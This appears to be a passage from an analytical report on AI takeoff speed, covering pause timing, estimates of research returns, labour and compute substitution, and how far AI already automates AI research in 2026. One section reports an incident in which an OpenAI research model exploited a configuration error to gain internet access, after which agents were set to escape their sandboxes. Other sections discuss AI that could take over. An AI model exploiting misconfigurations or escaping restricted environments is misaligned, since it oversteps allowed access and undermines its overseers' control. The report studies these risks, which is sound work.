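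Finnveden listed several reasons why AI labour might be worth less than it looks. If alignment methods depend on people checking the work, the number and speed of those people will limit the research. He pictured AIs inventing new programming languages and writing enormous programs in them, while a person tries to judge whether one line introduces a security hole. AI's strengths also differ from people's, so no fixed number of tokens will replace a researcher at every task. And a coalition could use only AI it was confident was safe, which would rule out any safe AI it was unsure about.

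A rival could also erase the whole lead at once by stealing the model, in which case the coalition would mainly have helped less careful people build superintelligence sooner. Training is expensive, so the coalition might have to sell access to its AI to pay for the next model, and selling access would probably reveal something about how the coalition made the AI. Finnveden thought automated research might prevent disaster even in a tense race, but he considered a collective slowdown much safer.

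### When to stop

The lead model favours stopping late, when the AI helpers are better, and Carlsmith argues for using limited restraint inside the sweet spot for the same reason. Slowing down before that point mostly gives more time to human researchers with weak tools, while slowing down after it means working alongside systems that could already disempower everyone.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues along the same lines from experience. He thinks that proposals to pause AI in 2023 made little sense because nobody could have used the time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers current models an almost endless source of insight into what goes wrong.

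Carlsmith has doubts about his own argument. The amount of restraint people can exercise may not be fixed. An early slowdown might make a later one easier, since governments and companies would have practised coordinating, built some of the mechanisms for it, and made policies that once looked extreme seem feasible. He also thinks that anyone who proposes to race to the brink and slow down at the last second deserves scepticism, because racing creates its own momentum. The sweet spot is a more dangerous place to wait than any earlier point. People's precautions may be all that prevents AI at that level from taking over, and the AI is capable enough to drive rapid progress if anyone uses it for that.

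These doubts matter most if takeoff is fast. In a slow takeoff, a company that has never stopped before has months to learn how, but at ten times today's pace it has about five weeks to agree that it is in the band, overrule the people who want to continue, and stop.

### Whether an early pause speeds up the later takeoff

People at OpenAI have long argued that early pauses do harm. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* quotes Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, making this argument. He thought that reaching AGI soon would probably bring a slower takeoff because there would be less of a compute overhang, meaning chips that developers could use for training but have not yet used. If regulators ban large training runs while factories keep making chips, the overhang grows, and developers can use it all quickly when the ban ends.

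Suppose everyone stops training and software research for six months just as AI reaches the bottom of the reference band, while the supply of chips keeps growing. Compute provides two doublings a year, so one doubling accumulates during the pause. If developers can use it as soon as they resume, AI jumps a quarter of the way through the band and takes nine months to cross the rest at today's pace. The pause adds six months at the bottom of the band but shortens the time spent crossing it by three months.

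A commenter on the post also estimated that a pause would add six months now and remove three months later, guessing that better algorithms matter about as much as better hardware. On that estimate, a pause helps only if a month later is worth less than two months now. Another commenter thought that time during takeoff was ten times as valuable for alignment research as time before it, which would make a pause a very bad choice.

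The effect of a pause depends on what stops. If regulators halt only the large training runs and software research continues, two doublings accumulate in six months, AI jumps halfway through the band when training resumes, and the pause gains no time overall. If chip production stops as well, nothing accumulates. One commenter thought chip factories might be easier to coordinate than software, because they depend on a fragile supply chain that a few participants could slow down for everyone.

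*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* makes a related argument about software. In this model, as in Davidson's, capability depends on investment, hardware efficiency and software efficiency combined. Takeoff begins when the three together reach a fixed level. If a pause holds software back, developers reach that level with more money and better chips, and more easy software improvements remain to be found. Bigger training computers can also run more copies of the finished model, so more AI researchers are available to find those improvements.

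The author simulated developers using up their available investment three times as fast before takeoff. The peak speed of progress rose from 25.5 to 28 factors of ten a year, or from 24 to 52 when the simulation also counted the extra AI researchers. The author mainly used investment to illustrate the effect but expected a software pause to have a similar one. The author called the numbers illustrative, and they are far too high to read as forecasts.

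The direction of the result follows almost directly from the assumption that takeoff starts when AI reaches a fixed level, whatever mix of inputs gets it there. The size of the result depends on arbitrary settings, such as a hundredfold jump in the pace of progress when takeoff begins. The author also noted that the argument could fail if takeoff speed matters little for safety, if takeoff is so fast that a modest slowdown would not help, or if the model greatly overestimates the benefit of extra AI researchers. Raising the growth of spending in Davidson's 2023 model also produced a faster takeoff, but the author did not consider this enough to confirm the argument. One commenter objected that the author's model treats the pool of possible investment as fixed, when spending on AI chips keeps enlarging it. Correcting this makes waiting look worse, because the unused pool grows in the meantime.

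The overhang argument is therefore a serious objection to a long pause that begins before the band and leaves chip factories running. It is a much weaker objection to a leader stopping near the top of the band, because most of the window is already over and the accumulated chips shorten only what comes afterwards. But they would shorten the period when people have to rely on AI that could take over, and a mistake in that period is harder to undo.

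### How long developers have stopped

In 2026 developers began to stop parts of their work for safety reasons, which gives some evidence of how long a pause they will accept. In September an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models and set teams of AI agents to try to escape from their restricted environments. The agents found several ways out, which the company says it fixed. It resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*).

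Anthropic's stop was longer and did not follow an incident. Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The delay was mainly meant to give the company time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) from theft and to improve its alignment, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The start moved from November to January, and Amodei said he would extend the delay if the safety work fell short. Staff who moved to security during the delay helped find and fix more than 18,000 problems in Anthropic's internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

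Of the two, Anthropic's delay is closer to the idea of using a lead to slow down, because the company gave up part of a lead to do safety work. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead.

The delay is hard to verify. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that both the original date and the new one come only from Anthropic's own documents. The company had already told investors in October, in the prospectus for its stock market listing, that it had put off pretraining for more than a month. The blogger takes this as evidence that Anthropic did move something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. He also reports an earlier, longer delay. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model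 from February to June and had probably lost a significant part of a lead of several months by doing so. But a company can use a model in its own research while withholding it from customers, so a late release does not necessarily slow progress.

Delaying one training run by six weeks may also slow progress by less than six weeks. If researchers keep improving algorithms during the delay, the next model will be better than it would have been without the delay, and the company will recover some of the lost time.

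Anthropic has also adopted a more regular pause. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on the capabilities of later models, though it may use it for safety work. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, and to let a government agency extend the wait.

The effect of such a wait depends on takeoff speed. In Burtsev's model, the delay between finding an improvement and benefiting from it limits how fast gains can compound. If that cycle takes six months, another 14 days lengthens it by about 8%. If AI has cut the cycle to one month, 14 days lengthens it by nearly half, and 90 days makes it four times as long. The true effect would be smaller, because the company's older models could continue capabilities research during the wait. Even so, a fixed wait is useful because it slows a fast takeoff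 considerably and a slow one only a little.

Mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a wait of 14 days per model generation hopelessly short. He supposes that six more generations of Anthropic's models separate the start of recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors, from the point where the company could no longer stop them. Six 14-day waits add up to 84 days. He calls six generations optimistic and assumes that nothing useful accumulates during the waits. His sum is right on those assumptions, but it leaves out the time each generation takes to train.

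### How much time an agreement could add

In his September essay, Amodei proposed a much longer delay than any company has accepted on its own. He wrote that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used the time to advance alignment. He stressed that pacing development does not mean halting it. Under his plan, companies would first give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree to limit the rate of progress, and finally governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. The evaluators matter to the idea of using a lead to slow down because they could confirm that a company had slowed down as it claimed.

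The table compares these lengths with two of the worked examples: the reference band at today's pace, and the software feedback loop that starts with a fivefold speed-up and has r = 1.4. Each row assumes that the stop falls inside the band and halts all progress, which none of the stops in 2026 did.

| Stop | Length | Window at today's pace | Window with the software loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 12 months | 3.7 months |
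| OpenAI's training pause | 11 days | 12.4 months | 4.1 months |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | 6 weeks | 13.4 months | 5.1 months |
| Whole lead of one company | 3 months | 15 months | 6.7 months |
| Whole American lead over China | 6 to 12 months | 18 to 24 months | 10 to 16 months |
| Amodei's request | 1 to 2 years | 24 to 36 months | 16 to 28 months |

The range for the American lead comes from Amodei's November essay, as reported by Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to him. By that estimate, no single company's lead is long enough to provide the extra year. The American companies together could provide it only if their lead were at the upper end of the range and they were willing to let China catch up.

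The faster AI can improve, the more developers would also have to slow down to gain an extra year. If the crossing takes a year at today's pace, developers moving at that pace would have to halve their speed to add a year. Developers moving ten times as fast would have to slow to just under today's pace, giving up the entire speed-up that AI had brought them.

Companies have so far made longer pauses conditional on their rivals pausing too. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic supported a pause only if several well-resourced developers in several countries stopped under the same conditions. Altman agreed in September that developers need to pace the frontier, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. But Freedom Bunker counts four frontier models that Google released between mid-October and 18 November, around the time Anthropic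 was holding back its training run. Even one rival that keeps going can use up the lead that lets a company slow down.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls a full stop "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Häggström thinks that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do. In the lead model, a company that stops alone and permanently adds only its lead to the window, unless its example persuades others. So the two disagree largely about how rivals and governments would respond, and the stops of 2026 provide little evidence about that.

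The size of the lead over China is also in dispute. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that it is larger than Amodei allows, especially if the question is whether Chinese developers would push the frontier much further themselves. The lead model assumes that rivals advance at the leader's old pace after they catch up, but developers who have been following someone else's results may slow down when there is nobody left to follow. If they do, a stop near the top of the band would last longer than the lead.

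The proposals for the longest slowdowns do not depend on a lead. Axios' *First look* (2026) described one in July, an international agreement under which the United States and China would accept a verified slowdown and develop superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. If the agreement included every capable developer, the length of the window would depend on how long the agreement held.

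## Estimates of diminishing returns and of how far research labour can replace compute

People who expect a window of months and people who expect years disagree about r, the returns to research, and about the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute. Both affect how fast AI would cross the band if nobody slowed down. Researchers have tried to estimate them from the record of past AI progress, which is short and poorly documented.

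### How researchers estimate r

When software efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by that of research effort. Suppose the computing power needed to train a model of a given quality halves every 9 months and the number of researchers doubles every 12. In three years, software efficiency doubles four times and effort doubles three times, so r is about 1.3. This estimate comes from a period when people did the research, and using it to model takeoff assumes that r stays the same when AI takes over.

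Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of Epoch AI used a more elaborate version of this calculation for several kinds of software, measuring effort by the number of researchers in each field. Eth and Davidson give the central estimates in their report for Forethought.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed for training) | 1.6 |
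| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Solvers for logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |

Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant of these to frontier AI, and their uncertainty range for its r is 0.8 to 2.4. They also made a cruder estimate for algorithms in general. The typical algorithm became about 28% more efficient each year on large problems, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year, which gives an r of 4. They advise treating that figure with extra caution.

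They then raised the estimates for two reasons. Better training algorithms multiply the gains from improving a finished model and from making it run faster, which they thought might double r. Better software also gives AI new abilities, which efficiency figures mostly don't include, and they thought this might double r again. Their best guess was therefore about 1 to 4. They lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 for a fixed stock of chips, because all the historical gains came while compute was growing. Each new scale of hardware may have made new easy improvements possible, and these would run out if the hardware stopped growing.

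These adjustments are about as large as the disagreement they are meant to settle. If AI starts with a fivefold speed-up and researchers don't duplicate each other's work, crossing the reference band takes about 3 months at an r of 2 and 18 months at an r of 0.5. With heavy duplication (a λ of 0.3), it takes 4 to 7 months over the same range of r.

### Whose work counts as effort

The estimates depend on whose work is counted. Ho and Whitfill, in their call for experiments, explain why counting papers in one field is a poor measure. Language models rely on residual connections, which pass signals past some layers of a network, and that idea owes much to work on images, so a count of language papers misses it. Counting only the staff of AI companies misses ideas from universities. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than the companies, so including it would lower the growth rate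 of effort and raise r. But some academic ideas may never work at the scale of a frontier model, in which case they should not count.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research group GovAI, Tadepalli (2026) collected several measures of software progress and several of effort. Dividing them in every combination shows how much the result depends on the choice of measures.

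| Measure of software progress | Effort: staff at frontier companies (1.2 doublings a year) | Effort: staff and experiment compute (1.7 doublings) | Effort: research staff across the sector (0.3 doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute needed to run a model at a fixed score on science questions (1.7 doublings a year) | 1.4 | 1.0 | 5.7 |
| Compute needed to train a language model to a fixed performance (1.4 doublings) | 1.2 | 0.9 | 4.8 |
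| Training gains that don't depend on scale (0.13 doublings) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The bottom row comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, of which a factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale and only a factor of 2.6 from changes whose benefit does not. If this is the right measure for a fixed stock of chips, software would almost stop improving soon after compute stopped growing. The result is also the best evidence for Eth and Davidson's worry about easy improvements at each new scale.

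Even this result would not by itself make the window last many years, because growth in compute alone would carry AI through the reference band in 24 months. With a low r, the window could last longer than that only if the band were wider or chip supply also slowed.

### Thin data on language models

Epoch estimates, from 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023, that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. If effort grew as fast as the staff of frontier companies, r could be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.1 based on that interval alone. The estimate is a single average over the period, so it can't show whether progress has sped up since companies began training models to reason at length before answering.

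Newer data are scarce, partly because outsiders have only uncertain estimates of the compute used for models released since 2024. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, list estimates that the efficiency of training, excluding its final stages, improves threefold a year, and that software as a whole improves 3.5-fold or tenfold a year. Using the threefold figure and their estimate that research inputs also triple each year, they get an r of 1. With a tenfold improvement and the same inputs, r would be 2.1. They also note that head counts mix researchers with other employees, and that no public data show how much compute companies use to run AI for research, a gap that will matter more as AI does more of the work.

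Better data would not remove all the doubt, because the growth equation may fail when AI takes over the research. Economists designed it for whole economies, where research inputs grow by a few percent a year, and Ho and Whitfill object to using it where inputs grow by orders of magnitude in a few years. The equation has no hard limit on how much work can happen in parallel, so it allows almost immediate progress if enough researchers arrive at once. It also treats better AI as more copies of the same researcher, but nobody knows whether a system that is twice as capable is equivalent to two researchers or a hundred.

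### When compute counts as a research input

Ho and Whitfill also estimated r from the growth of one company, OpenAI, after late 2022, rather than from paper counts. Each year, its spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold, its staff about 2.3-fold and software efficiency about threefold. They weighted compute and staff by their shares of research spending, estimating compute's share at 59% to 75% and using two thirds. On those figures, total research input grew about 3.2-fold a year, which makes r about 0.96.

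They then considered what happens when AI supplies all the labour but the stock of chips stays fixed. They assumed an elasticity of exactly 1, with labour counting for only a third of the total input. Each doubling of software doubles the number of AI researchers but adds only a third of a doubling to research input, so the loop speeds up only if r is above 3. Ho and Whitfill had used paper counts to estimate r, with central estimates of 1.26 for image recognition and 1.89 for language models. All three central estimates are below 3. The top of the range for language models, 3.21, is just above it.

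The result looks less decisive for the alignment research window. The table starts from a fivefold speed-up in software progress, holds compute fixed and assumes no duplicated work.

| Estimate | r | One third of r | Band crossed, if AI labour can replace all research input | Band crossed, if compute keeps its two-thirds weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's staff and compute | 0.96 | 0.32 | 5.0 months | 11.6 months |
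| Image recognition papers | 1.26 | 0.42 | 3.9 months | 8.2 months |
| Language model papers | 1.89 | 0.63 | 3.1 months | 6.0 months |

Accounting for compute roughly doubles the length of the window and rules out a lasting explosion, but AI still crosses the band within a year. Compute has a larger effect on the window by lowering the starting speed. If labour has a weight of one third, a fivefold speed-up takes 125 times today's research labour. With only eight times today's labour, progress starts at twice today's pace, and the crossings in the last column take 29, 21 and 15 months. Expecting a window of more than a year therefore means assuming that AI labour is scarce at first and that r is low.

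The threefold cut also assumes that a fixed amount of compute allows only a fixed number of experiments. If better algorithms let each experiment use less compute, as Davidson argues, the cut would disappear, because each doubling of software would double the number of experiments as well as the number of researchers. The cut would remain in full only if more efficient algorithms did not increase the number of useful experiments researchers could run. Eth and Davidson halve r, a judgement that falls between these two cases.

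### An estimate that does not assume full automation

Most estimates of r describe a world where AI already does all the research. Tadepalli instead models AI taking over tasks gradually and separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research a unit of compute supplies on the tasks AI can do, and capability is the share of research tasks AI can do at all. Progress keeps accelerating only if both improve fast enough. If capability improves too slowly, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress, while developers spread the same AI labour over more tasks when efficiency lags.

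His efficiency return is the same quantity as r. He estimates it at 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52, by pooling four measures. The measure of scale-independent gains has a weight of one sixth, and leaving it out would raise the estimate to about 1.26.

To estimate the capability return, Tadepalli used the time horizons published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's figures show time horizons doubling every 131 days since 2023. To convert longer horizons into automated work, Tadepalli estimated how much research time goes into tasks of each length by fitting a curve to the tasks on which METR had timed people. The curve implied that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs a person. He attributed 46% of horizon growth to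 software and estimated a capability return of 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

The fit is fragile because the part of the curve that matters covers tasks that take people longer than four hours, and only 15 of METR's 96 timed tasks took that long. If he starts the curve at one hour instead, the capability return falls to about 1.4, which is still above his efficiency return. The efficiency return was the lower of the two in 80% of his simulations.

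Self-sustaining acceleration occurred in 49% of those simulations, but Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as a probability. Better knowledge of how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs together. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

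His model omits experiment compute, so the 49% applies only if cognitive labour alone limits research. It also concerns acceleration that continues without end, which makes little difference to how quickly AI crosses the reference band. With a fivefold start, the crossing takes 4.5 months at an r of 1.07 and 4.8 months at an r of 1.

### Whether labour can replace compute

Economists' estimates for factories were the main evidence on substitution until Whitfill and Wu studied AI companies directly. They collected data on staff numbers, salaries, chip rental prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. This gave them 27 observations, each for one company in one year.

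Economists can estimate how easily research labour replaces compute from the way companies respond to prices. A company that minimises the cost of a given amount of research will shift towards whichever input becomes cheaper, and the elasticity of substitution measures the size of that shift. If the elasticity is 2, the company uses 2% more compute per employee when salaries rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. Labour and compute are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case fixed compute caps the speed of research.

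Whitfill and Wu fitted the data in two ways. In the raw-compute version, the inputs to research are labour and computing power. The frontier-experiments version replaces computing power with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Each such experiment needs more compute as the largest models grow.

| | Raw compute | Frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
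| Estimated elasticity | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Standard error | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| Standard error, allowing for doubtful data | 0.66 | 0.42 |

The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At an elasticity of zero, labour and experiments are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.

The two versions disagree because the price of compute fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose relative to salaries, as models grew faster than chips got cheaper. Companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute. Since compute was getting cheaper, this suggests they were using it in place of people. But if the input is near-frontier experiments, companies spent a growing share on something that was getting more expensive, which suggests that people could not replace it.

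The next table applies these results to the reference band, assuming fixed compute, equal weights on the two inputs, and no increase in the difficulty of finding ideas.

| Elasticity | 10 times today's labour | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (raw compute) | 5.2 months | 3 weeks | 2 days |
| 0.89 (raw compute, different compute prices) | 8.2 months | 3.3 months | 1.5 months |
| 0 (frontier experiments) | 24 months | 24 months | 24 months |

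The two-day figure is not believable, since a single experiment can take longer. It comes from extending a pattern in the budgets of four companies to a thousandfold increase in labour. The bottom row is also extreme, because it means that no number of AI researchers, however good, could speed up software at all. In that case, if compute kept growing at its recent rate, AI would cross the band in 12 months with or without AI researchers.

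### How much weight the study can bear

The middle row comes from one of Whitfill and Wu's robustness checks, in which they calculated the price of compute differently. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but an elasticity of 0.89 would make research labour and compute complements instead of substitutes. It is also close to the range Davidson prefers. When they used only data from 2020 onwards, the raw-compute elasticity fell to 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, which is compatible with either substitutes or complements. The frontier-experiments estimate stayed near or below zero in every check.

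That consistency is less reassuring than it looks, because the companies don't publish their research compute. Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, although that number is one of the two inputs whose effect they want to measure. It also puts the same training figures on both sides of the regression, which helps to explain why the frontier version fits the data almost perfectly. They acknowledge that the frontier estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed over time. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. Companies may define research and training differently, but the gap between this split and the assumed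 one-third is large enough to cast doubt on any constant ratio.

The method also assumes that companies buy the cheapest mix of inputs. One reader guessed that Anthropic would gain more from doubling its researchers than from doubling its chips, although it spends more on chips. If so, something other than price is limiting its hiring, perhaps the difficulty of absorbing new staff quickly. Whitfill agreed that such difficulties could bias the result. Like the factory estimates, the study can't show what happens when researchers become faster or more capable.

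Whitfill and Wu leave open which version is right. The raw-compute version uses better data. But if it were correct, adjusting for the size of training runs should not have changed the elasticity, which in fact changed drastically. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive.

Whitfill and Wu argued that if labour and compute are complements, a software explosion is implausible, because it would require ideas to become easier to find as software improved. Davidson replied that better software lets each experiment use less compute. Whitfill accepted this for the raw-compute version of the analysis and said it had changed his view. In the frontier version, the saving cancels out because experiments grow along with the models. Davidson answers that a developer could stop making its models more capable for a while, so that experiments need less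 compute as software improves. Its AI would stay at one point in the band during the pause, and its next full-sized training run could then cross several doublings at once. The alignment research window might therefore last longer overall but still include very little time near the top of the band.

### Evidence that would narrow the range

Most of the disagreement between the two versions is about whether small experiments can replace large ones. If algorithms that work in small training runs reliably work in large ones, developers don't need many near-frontier experiments, and the raw-compute version is closer to the truth. Ho and Whitfill propose testing this by running the same innovations at several scales. They also suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much software progress they make.

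Cunningham and colleagues propose randomising labour and compute across teams inside a company. Because this would be expensive, they suggest varying AI labour instead of human labour, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

The survey of managers could rule out an elasticity near zero but not much else. At that elasticity, doubling the researchers would achieve nothing, and managers would probably know if that were true. With equal weights on labour and compute, doubling the researchers speeds up progress by 47% at an elasticity of 2.58, by 41% at 1 and by 38% at 0.7, and no manager could tell these speedups apart. A trial with ten times the labour would separate these elasticities better, because progress would be 4.6 times as fast at 2.58 and about 2.4 times as fast at 0.7. A company could run such a trial now by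 giving some teams many more AI agents but no more chips for experiments.

Ho and Whitfill also want experiments that measure how much software progress comes from better training data, while holding algorithms constant. If most of it does, they would think an explosion less likely, although AI might also learn to produce better data. They don't expect experiments to settle the matter, partly because testing whether an innovation works at the frontier takes a frontier-sized training run, which few organisations can afford. One reader doubted that experiments would add much to existing machine learning research, and thought it more useful to study which research tasks AI still can't do, and why.

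## How strongly AI speeds up AI research in 2026

AI now does a large share of the work at the companies that build it. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues made a first attempt to work out how strong this feedback loop is, in the paper that supplied some of the estimates of r in the previous section. They concluded that the loop is probably still too weak to keep AI progress accelerating by itself, although it seems to be getting stronger.

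### How strong the loop has to be

Their test is for self-sustaining acceleration, which means that progress keeps speeding up while the number of researchers and the stock of chips stay fixed. Two kinds of feedback determine whether this happens. One is the effect of past improvements on how hard the next ones are to find. The other is the software feedback loop, which Cunningham and colleagues call the core loop. They measure both as elasticities, meaning the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. Software progress accelerates by itself if the two add up to more than 1:

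(effect of existing software on the rate of improvement) + (effect of AI capability on the rate of improvement × effect of software on AI capability) > 1

In the growth equation for software, the first term is 1 − β. Moving it to the other side and dividing by β turns the condition into a product that includes r:

r × (extra research effort from extra capability) × (extra capability from better software) > 1

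Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks, and estimated the last factor at 6.5 from the relationship between models' training compute and their scores. Each doubling of effective compute therefore adds about 4.5 points to the index, which makes the reference band about 18 points wide.

The remaining factor then has to be larger than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index has to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so the company would pass the test if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 raised its research productivity by 15%.

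### The estimate of 9%

Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual figure by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, together with its coding agent Claude Code, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. For the productivity gain over those 16 points, Cunningham and colleagues used the fourfold increase that Anthropic's staff reported after working with another model, Claude Mythos Preview. Spread evenly, that is about 9% a point. Meeting the threshold of 15% a point would have taken a gain of more than ninefold.

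They think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. It also measures people's output, and research needs compute as well. If labour counts for a third of research input, as Ho and Whitfill estimated for OpenAI, a fourfold gain in labour productivity multiplies total research effort by only 1.6, or 3% per point.

The threshold is as uncertain as the estimate, because it depends on r. If software improves tenfold a year instead of threefold, r is 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, below the estimate. If research inputs now grow ninefold a year while software still improves threefold, r is 0.5 and the threshold rises to 31%. Faster growth in inputs is plausible. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months, so the share must have started under 1%.

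The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the feedback has probably strengthened during that time. If AI raised productivity by half over the first 8 points and the rest of the fourfold gain came over the last 8, the recent figure would be 13% a point, close to the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect this kind of rise because going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did, so they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In a separate note, Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration very loose and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

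A loop below the threshold still speeds up progress. If r and λ both equal 1, staff and compute stay fixed, and AI gives no help, each doubling of software takes twice as long as the last. At 9% a point, each doubling takes only about a third longer than the last. AI's help would then offset more than half of the increase in research difficulty, and companies are also adding staff and compute.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

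The core loop needs only AI that is good at improving algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow capability and contrast it with the broad capabilities that produce value across the economy. AI could improve much faster at making training code efficient than at running a business or treating patients.

For broad capabilities to accelerate, gains in software efficiency must also keep improving them. That may stop if, for example, AI runs short of data about messy real-world tasks. Cunningham and colleagues expect a narrow acceleration first, which would be strongest in work that a computer can check, such as programming, games and parts of mathematics. They add that it could spread to broad capabilities if, say, a narrow system discovered a much more efficient way for AI to learn.

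The acceleration could also be confined to some parts of AI research, producing a "growth spurt." Suppose a training run has two stages that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that stage's compute to zero, the whole run would be only twice as efficient. That is one doubling, a quarter of the reference band, and further progress would depend on the stage that AI can't improve. Some parts of the software also have little room to improve. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

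This distinction matters because the window's two edges may depend on different skills. AI can practise hacking on computers, and the results are much easier to score than those of alignment research. A narrow acceleration might therefore bring AI to the top of the band without improving its alignment research as much.

### What the companies report

Outsiders know little about how much AI contributes to research inside AI companies. According to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the evidence depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by the companies.

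Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. The company says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

The company also polled 130 research employees in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The company thinks the true gain was somewhat lower.

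Anthropic's data also suggest that AI is getting better at deciding what to do next. The company took 129 moments from research sessions when a researcher had taken an unproductive path, showed Claude models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. Anthropic's best model had the better suggestion 51% of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview did 64% of the time in April 2026. Since Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, this doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. The company says that large gaps remain in choosing which goals to pursue.

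In September, Anthropic began publishing an R&D Automation Index. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. At AL4, AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic put 26% of its AI research and development at this level in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at or above AL3, the level at which AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and none was at AL5. The company based these figures on internal records such as Slack messages. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to give outside evaluators access to check measures like these.

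The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months does not translate directly into speed. If the index measures the share of time that people used to spend on each kind of work, and the work Claude leads now takes them no time, people could get 1.35 times as much done. To reach the fourfold gain that staff reported, AI would also have to make the remaining 74% of the work about three times as fast.

### Why more code does not mean equally faster progress

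Writing code is only part of AI research. If researchers used to spend 40% of their time on it, and AI made that part eight times as fast, they would get about 1.5 times as much done overall. This is Amdahl's law again, and Anthropic is already seeing its effect. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint as Claude writes more code. Claude now also reviews every proposed change. In a retrospective test, its reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chat website.

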